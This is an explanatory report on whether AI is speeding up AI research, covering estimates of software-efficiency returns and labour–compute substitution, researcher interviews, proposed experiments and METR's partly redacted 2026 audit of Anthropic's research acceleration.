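He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Its returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations.

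### How fast AI software is becoming more efficient

Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24 percent. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. Efficiency growth matters more because the efficiency returns are so close to 1 that a slightly different rate often changes the outcome. Capability is usually well above its threshold, so changing k or σ rarely does. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

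The number of automated researchers that a stock of chips can support depends on how efficiently the models run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement of this efficiency. It tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. It used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices near the cost of running them. After removing the effect of better hardware, which cut the cost about 1.3-fold a year, it found that software cut the cost 3.2-fold a year.

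The 90 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times cheaper. By itself, that puts the efficiency returns anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2. The models also covered only April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli therefore gives this estimate half the weight and divides the rest equally among three studies of training:

| Evidence | Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|
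| Cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image-recognition program to a fixed level | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 0.10 |

The last estimate is so low because of a finding by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs, and only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help equally at any scale.

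This could matter a great deal if the stock of chips is fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, then have no effect until the company gets more compute. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies were building larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other improvements, and past data can't show how many they would find.

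Some estimates are much higher than any in the table. Cunningham and colleagues cite one from Epoch AI of tenfold a year for all the software that goes into a model, including the training it gets after the main run. With that figure, the efficiency returns would be 2.7. Raw prices have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but those declines partly reflect cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins. Companies can also make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times as much compute to train it, which they couldn't keep doing with a fixed number of chips.

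The growth of research effort may be less certain than Tadepalli's simulations assume. If experiment compute counts as effort, effort has grown at a rate of about 1.15 a year and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. If the relevant staff include all AI researchers and engineers, whose number grows only about 23 percent a year, the returns rise to more than 4. Tadepalli's range includes only the first of these possibilities.

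### How close current systems are

METR's note on recursive self-improvement summarises the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The paper estimates how much more useful to research AI would have to become before progress sustained its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The calculation has three steps:

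- Software efficiency has recently tripled each year, and so has research effort, so r is about 1.
- Each doubling of software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from the effect of training compute, on the assumption that better software works like more compute.
- With r at 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. That requires about 15 percent more research effort for each point.

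They estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9 percent per point. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best public model went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of 16 points. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

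The same 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by almost 12 to reach the threshold. Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive in autumn 2026, but they were using a more capable internal model. If that model scored higher than Opus 4.8, their rating was still below the threshold. Self-reports also tend to be too high, and total research effort rises proportionally less than engineers' productivity because research also needs compute.

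Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration but that the feedback is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 probably understates how much the latest models help. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

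METR calls the calibration "very loose", and the uncertainty about where the threshold lies is larger than the gap between the threshold and the estimated 9 percent. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, while research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent per point. The estimated 9 percent would then exceed it. This does not mean that a software intelligence explosion has begun, because the 9 percent is probably too high and the tenfold estimate is at the top of the published range.

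Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, total cost can't fall by more than half. Gains are also limited when a component is near a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip's arithmetic circuits at 50 percent of their capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs. An r measured during such a burst would be too high for later years.

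### Experiments that would measure r

More historical data won't settle the question quickly, because researchers and compute have grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An experiment can change one and hold the other fixed. Since r = λ/β, it would have to measure both how much extra researchers help at one time (λ) and how quickly improvements get harder to find (β).

A company could estimate λ by randomising the size of its research teams as well as their compute budgets. That is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they typically answered that doubling both would produce 1.6 times as much progress, λ would be about 0.7.

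Measuring β takes longer because researchers have to track the same problem as it gets harder. In one possible test, AI agents would work on a fixed task, such as training a small language model with less compute, and researchers would record how many hours of agent work each successive halving of compute took. If each halving took less than twice as much work as the one before, r would be above 1 for that task. Results from a small model might still be misleading if the best improvements appear only in large training runs. Ho and Whitfill therefore want tests of how well improvements carry over from small runs to large ones, although few organisations have enough compute to run them. They also propose testing how much software progress comes from better data, which automated researchers may find harder to produce than better algorithms.

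A different experiment would test the 15 percent threshold directly. A company could randomly assign older and newer models to its researchers and compare what they achieve. If the models were one point apart, the effect would be hard to detect among the normal differences between researchers, but at ten points it should be clear. With a ten-point gap, the newer model would raise research effort nearly fivefold at 15 percent per point, but only about 2.4-fold at the current estimate of 9 percent.

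AI companies could improve the estimates without new experiments by publishing records they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024 and, like Chan and colleagues, for a breakdown of research spending. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Spending shares are useful because a company that manages its budget well moves money to whichever input adds the most research per dollar. Once it has done so, an input's share of spending is roughly the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 percent.

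Tadepalli's results suggest measuring efficiency first. A company could run each new model on an unchanged set of research tasks and record the compute needed to reach the same score. If its research staff kept growing 2.4-fold a year, that compute would have to fall by more than a factor of 2.4 each year to meet his efficiency condition.

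## Can automated researchers make up for scarce experiments?

Even with r above 1, automated researchers can't keep accelerating AI progress if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is below 1, the pace of progress eventually reaches a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu's two opposite estimates are the most direct evidence on σ so far, and they differ because of a single assumption.

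Whitfill and Wu first worked out what each value would mean for a software intelligence explosion once AI can fully replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. With a share of one third, r would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed human staff could then set off an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

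### Two estimates from the same data

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of the response gives σ:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of a FLOP. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

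Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and several of the inputs involved guesswork:

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from the data company PitchBook | Includes operations and product staff |
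| Wages | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Rough estimates where there are no accounts |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used | Companies also own chips, and the mix is a guess |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models | Years without a major model repeat the previous year's figure |
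| Research compute | One third of training compute | Rests on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |

When Whitfill and Wu measure compute in FLOP, they estimate σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments, so in their second version they divide research compute by training compute to count how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its own frontier training. They then estimate σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

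The same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth relative to wages, while companies raise research compute per employee 100-fold. Counted in FLOP, σ is 2, because companies shifted strongly towards the cheaper input. Now suppose the largest training runs also grew 100-fold. An experiment of that size takes 100 times as many FLOP at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. Companies still run as many of these experiments per employee as before. Counted in experiments, σ is 0, because companies have not replaced any of them with extra researchers.

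It isn't clear which version is right. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ completely. The second relies on data in which research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute every year, so the number of frontier-sized experiments per company never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

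The one-third figure also looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there are no yearly figures to check that.

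Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different samples and prices:

| | σ, counting FLOP | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This overstates the similarity in the first column, where the estimate of 0.89 is below 1 and the estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of about 0.65, so the true value could also be below 1. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

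### Reasons to doubt a low ceiling

The history of AI is evidence against a low ceiling on what researchers can do with a given number of FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute budgets of notable models. If compute budgets for experiments grew as fast, they rose about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2025.

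The maximum pace of progress with unlimited researchers is proportional to compute. The manufacturing estimate implies that unlimited researchers could speed up today's progress at most 5.7-fold. If so, unlimited researchers in 2012 could not have reached even a ten-millionth of today's pace. Yet in the years after 2012, the compute needed to match AlexNet was already halving every 16 months, about half the recent pace for language models.

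A sceptic can answer that in 2012 ideas were easier to find and experiments were much smaller. A company with a hundred-millionth of today's compute could still test ideas at the largest scale of its time. The history is therefore evidence against the idea that FLOP limits research progress, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the number of frontier-sized experiments limits it.

Tom Davidson of Forethought also replies to this. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against a σ near zero if the measured software progress came from research, but some of it may have come from the growth of the training runs themselves.

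Davidson also argues that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The two inputs then grow at the same rate, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, whatever the value of σ.

That works only if experiments on models of a given ability still teach researchers something about better ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for learning from small experiments in their second version. They find that this doesn't change the condition if automated researchers are no better than people at learning from small experiments. If automated researchers could learn as much from an experiment a hundredth the size of a frontier run as from the run itself, and later from one a ten-thousandth the size, the ceiling would keep rising.

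Small experiments can also mislead. An AI researcher whom Forethought interviewed pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tested it only on the smaller models could have abandoned the method.

A third reply is that better researchers choose better experiments. The economic estimates of σ measure the effect of having more workers, but AI systems may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was a sixfold speedup, which would exceed the 5.7-fold ceiling even if no researcher were better than the best human.

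Eight guesses are weak evidence, and more intelligence may improve judgement only up to a point. One interviewee thought that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose experiments. Another said that designing them almost optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Companies that can see which ideas worked for their rivals still need many experiments of their own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

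Some evidence suggests that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. These percentages don't measure how much compute the better decisions would save.

Davidson has two further objections to using estimates from manufacturing. The estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also tend to cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Fast automated researchers might reorganise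 AI research in days or weeks, for example by concentrating on improvements that need little compute.

Davidson concludes that ρ, the exponent in the ceiling formula, is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would limit progress only modestly until research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware, and very tentatively puts the chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent.

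### Methods that pay off only at scale

Two sets of experiments support Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most software gains depend on scale. Earlier work had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues first took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), changed one part at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text with the same accuracy.

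| Newer method | Replaces | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

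Undoing four of the newer choices together made the transformer only 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplying the effects measured in separate tests would give 3.55 times. Even compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that developers used before transformers, the complete modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient in these small tests.

The advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, however. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, the largest with 20 to 30 million parameters, and fitted this formula:

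L − L₀ = A · C^(−α)

L is the prediction error, L₀ is the error that no model can avoid, C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the avoidable error by 14 percent for the LSTM and 19 percent for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage in compute roughly doubles with every tenfold increase.

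The other gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, the study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The mistake mattered little at the scales Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but more at larger ones.

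At the scale of 2023 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that:

- the switch from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times as efficient;
- the Chinchilla correction added a factor of 3.7;
- gains that don't depend on scale added a factor of 2.6.

Together these come to about 3,360, about half the 6,930 in an earlier version of the paper. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of the total depends on scale. The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments that used around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP to 2023 runs that used about 10²². If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap.

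These results support both sides of the argument about small experiments. The final runs took only three days on eight old graphics chips, yet they showed that transformers improve faster with scale. An automated researcher could test thousands of new ideas in the same way. But the runs could not establish how large the advantage would be at full scale, and Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion partly because their models were small. Researchers may therefore be able to identify promising methods with small experiments at several sizes, but still need large runs to choose among them.

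If compute stops growing, methods like the transformer stop becoming more valuable, and new methods of the same kind are harder to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the results, estimates that with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. With the same research effort, this would roughly halve r, lowering the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 1. Nearly all of the remaining progress comes from the single switch to transformers, so progress would be much slower in a period without such an invention.

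The dependence on scale may be even stronger than this. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold and 20-fold, which increased with compute. However, the experiments exclude data quality, reasoning models and most other advances since 2023, and nobody has measured how much those depend on scale.

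A company could also make more progress with a fixed stock of chips if it stopped expanding later, at a larger scale. If each level of compute makes new methods possible, a company that stopped after reaching 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that don't work at today's scale. Past progress at a fixed scale would then be a poor guide to what automated researchers could find.

### What AI researchers expected

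Forethought's interviews about companies with 900 times the cognitive labour (30 copies of each employee, thinking 30 times as fast) took place in March 2024, with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In the scenario, the copies had their own compute, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. Each researcher first considered a past project that had taken at least a month, then AI progress as a whole. In the table, the researchers' answers are converted into speedups:

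| Researcher | Past project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3× for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 20× for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10× | 10× for 3 years' worth, about 3× for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3× for 3 years' worth, 5–10× for 10 years' worth |

With 900 times the labour, and labour and compute weighted equally, the ceiling formula gives a speedup of 2 when ρ is −1, 4.8 when it is −0.4, 10 when it is −0.2 and 17 when it is −0.1. The five researchers therefore disagreed roughly as much as the economists do. Four of them answered about 3 for at least one period, which implies a ceiling not much above 3. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, partly because of his own conversations with AI researchers, but these answers don't support that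 view.

Most of the five said experiments were the main bottleneck, and one said companies already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They also mentioned that it is difficult to divide work among so many copies, and that real-world data is slow to collect in fields such as robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control.

They differed most on how far the copies could get around these limits. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scales ranged from 5 percent to tenfold, and estimates for better allocation of staff and chips ranged from 5 percent to between tenfold and hundredfold. One researcher expected large gains from better scaffolding and from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), because fine-tuning uses little compute and is limited more by talent.

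Five people are too few for an average to mean much. The interviewers found the five through their own professional contacts and think the group best represents researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents could do substantial research, so all five had to imagine what working with such agents would be like.

### An experiment that could settle it

Past data can't separate the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model, because companies increased their staff, their research compute and the size of their models together. The randomised trial of team sizes and compute budgets that Cunningham and colleagues suggest could separate them, especially if the company pushed the two inputs in opposite directions. Suppose some teams get ten times the usual research labour, mostly from AI agents, but only a tenth of the usual compute. If both inputs have equal weight,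 the formula predicts very different results:

| σ | Progress compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| 0 (about what Whitfill and Wu find when counting frontier experiments) | 0.1× |
| 0.71 (US manufacturing) | 0.4× |
| 0.83 (the low end of Davidson's range) | 0.6× |
| 1 | 1× |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's estimate when counting FLOP) | 3.5× |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ 35-fold here, so even a fairly noisy experiment could distinguish them. Adding teams with only extra labour and teams with only extra compute would show whether the equal weights are right. Adding teams with ten times as much of both would show how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

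The company would have to judge the results at full scale. If it compared the teams' methods only on small models, it would favour teams with little compute and miss the kind of failure that worries the sceptics. It could test each team's best method in a few much larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. To find out, the company could repeat the trial with its next, larger generation of models. If teams with little compute fell further behind the second time, that would show that larger models need larger experiments.

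The trial should also last for months, so that teams with many agents and few chips have time to change how they work. A result from the first few weeks could make the bottleneck look worse than it is.

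## How much has research already sped up?

The best evidence so far of how much AI adds to research comes from an outside audit of one company, though a randomised trial would be the cleanest way to measure it. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

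### METR's audit of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

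Anthropic gave the team most of the data it asked for. The AI blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself). It includes:

- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released;
- past gains in the efficiency of training models and of running them;
- training compute;
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances;
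- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents;
- surveys in which staff rated how much AI helped them.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and it could redact anything non-public from the finished report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still tell readers which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but it admits that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

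The main measure that METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9× (95 percent interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9× |
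| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment, using all the evidence | about 2× (plausibly 1.3–3×) |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress at its former pace in one year. Part of that progress can't be seen from outside, because it comes from three models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that Anthropic had not released. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

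The 1.4x is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Any such ratio depends heavily on its baseline. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was 20 percent higher than its scores indicated, the 1.9x shrinks to about 1.6x.

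METR acknowledges this problem, noting that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also warns that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, while much real work has no clear answer. For example, one of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of a popular programming benchmark. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

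The true acceleration could also be larger than 2x. Some growth rates seemed to rise again shortly before the audit ended, and METR has seen cases where the index rose more slowly than the models' practical effects.

Revenue is one way to check those practical effects, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that growth in the combined revenue of leading AI companies sped up to an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. But he finds that most of this speedup would have happened even if each company had kept growing at its earlier rate. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

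Before the audit, METR's researchers had reason to expect a smaller number, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. Most of the staff on the project ended up believing in the doubling, though they still disagreed about it. Their change of mind after seeing the data is some evidence that the redacted material is strong, but much weaker evidence than the material itself would provide.

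### What Anthropic had disclosed

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a less definite private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

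The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic must meet two conditions to count as having reached "dramatic acceleration". Its models must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs.

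Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the audit, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to list on the stock market that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed the threshold. METR also said that the public version of the August document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

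Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands on the threshold. The yearly growth of research compute would be the most useful figure to include, because the largest public disagreement about the audit is over that number.

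### How much of the doubling is due to AI

METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons for that figure are redacted. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to the public version, people at Anthropic still run the research and use AI mostly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions by itself.

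Training compute is only one kind of compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, because otherwise their extra ideas would wait in a queue. He borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

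software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers five times as productive and the company also gives them five times the research compute, the extra labour speeds up progress 2.4-fold (5^0.55) and the extra compute speeds it up 2.1-fold (5^0.45). On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined effect. If METR's 80 percent covers both inputs, AI's contribution is 55 percent of that, or 44 percent. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half, and says the result does not depend on this particular equation.

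The argument is plausible, but research compute was also growing before October 2025, so it can explain an acceleration only if it began to grow faster. Anthropic may not have acted on its incentive to buy more chips, especially in a year when it was short of compute for its customers. METR had data on the company's compute and may have taken this into account, but outsiders can't tell.

How much of the speedup AI caused also depends on whether indirect effects count. If Anthropic bought extra research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too, and METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's figure could both be right. The direct effect is more useful for forecasting, because the indirect effect stops when the company can't get more chips.

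The share of the speedup attributed to AI makes a moderate difference to AI's estimated effect. If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace 1.8-fold. If AI accounts for less than half, it would have raised the pace less than 1.5-fold. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, an 80 percent share would mean that AI alone raised it 1.24-fold.

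METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is meaningful evidence against the view that automated researchers will soon be stuck waiting for experiments, since METR could see far more of a company's internal records than earlier researchers could. But METR changed its mind several times as more detailed information arrived, and it is not confident in its answer. Its detailed analysis is also redacted.

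### Why a 12-fold gain for staff can mean a twofold gain for the company

Anthropic's staff reported the 12-fold gain in informal polls on the company's Slack. Earlier in 2026, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain, according to The Indian Express.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for individual employees does not mean an equal speedup for the company. METR (2026) had made similar complaints in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little information about the overall risk because of the small number of participants, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them.

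The meaning of "12 times as productive" is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. A company gets a fourfold "serial labour acceleration" from AI if it would be just as happy to have no AI assistance and staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4x by this definition in April 2026. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and half in meetings and reviews. If AI makes only the coding 12 times as fast, the overall gain is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8-fold.

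Even a real 12-fold gain in labour would speed up progress by far less than 12-fold, for two reasons. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to show how much they matter.

The first is that better software is only part of progress, and the growth of training compute has not sped up. If software used to supply half of the progress, it has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable.

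The second is that researchers need experiments. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, and the compute does not grow any faster than before, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling it therefore takes nine times the labour. Greenblatt's formula gives labour slightly more weight and so requires less of it:

| Share of earlier progress that came from software | Software speedup needed to double the total | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, Greenblatt's weights |
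|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.5× | 6× | 5× |
| Half | 3× | 9× | 7× |
| Two fifths | 3.5× | 12× | 10× |

The last row corresponds to training compute growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, both common estimates for the industry. Cotra allows for other causes of some of the acceleration and arrives at 4 to 9 times the labour. She then raises this to about 10, because a company that progresses faster uses up its easy improvements faster and needs more and more help from AI to hold the new pace.

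Her figure is close to the 12 that staff reported, but this is only slightly reassuring. She describes her estimate as very uncertain, and reasonable changes to the assumptions move it anywhere from about 4 to more than 12. If Anthropic's research compute grew as much as Tadepalli suspects, the labour gain could also be far smaller.

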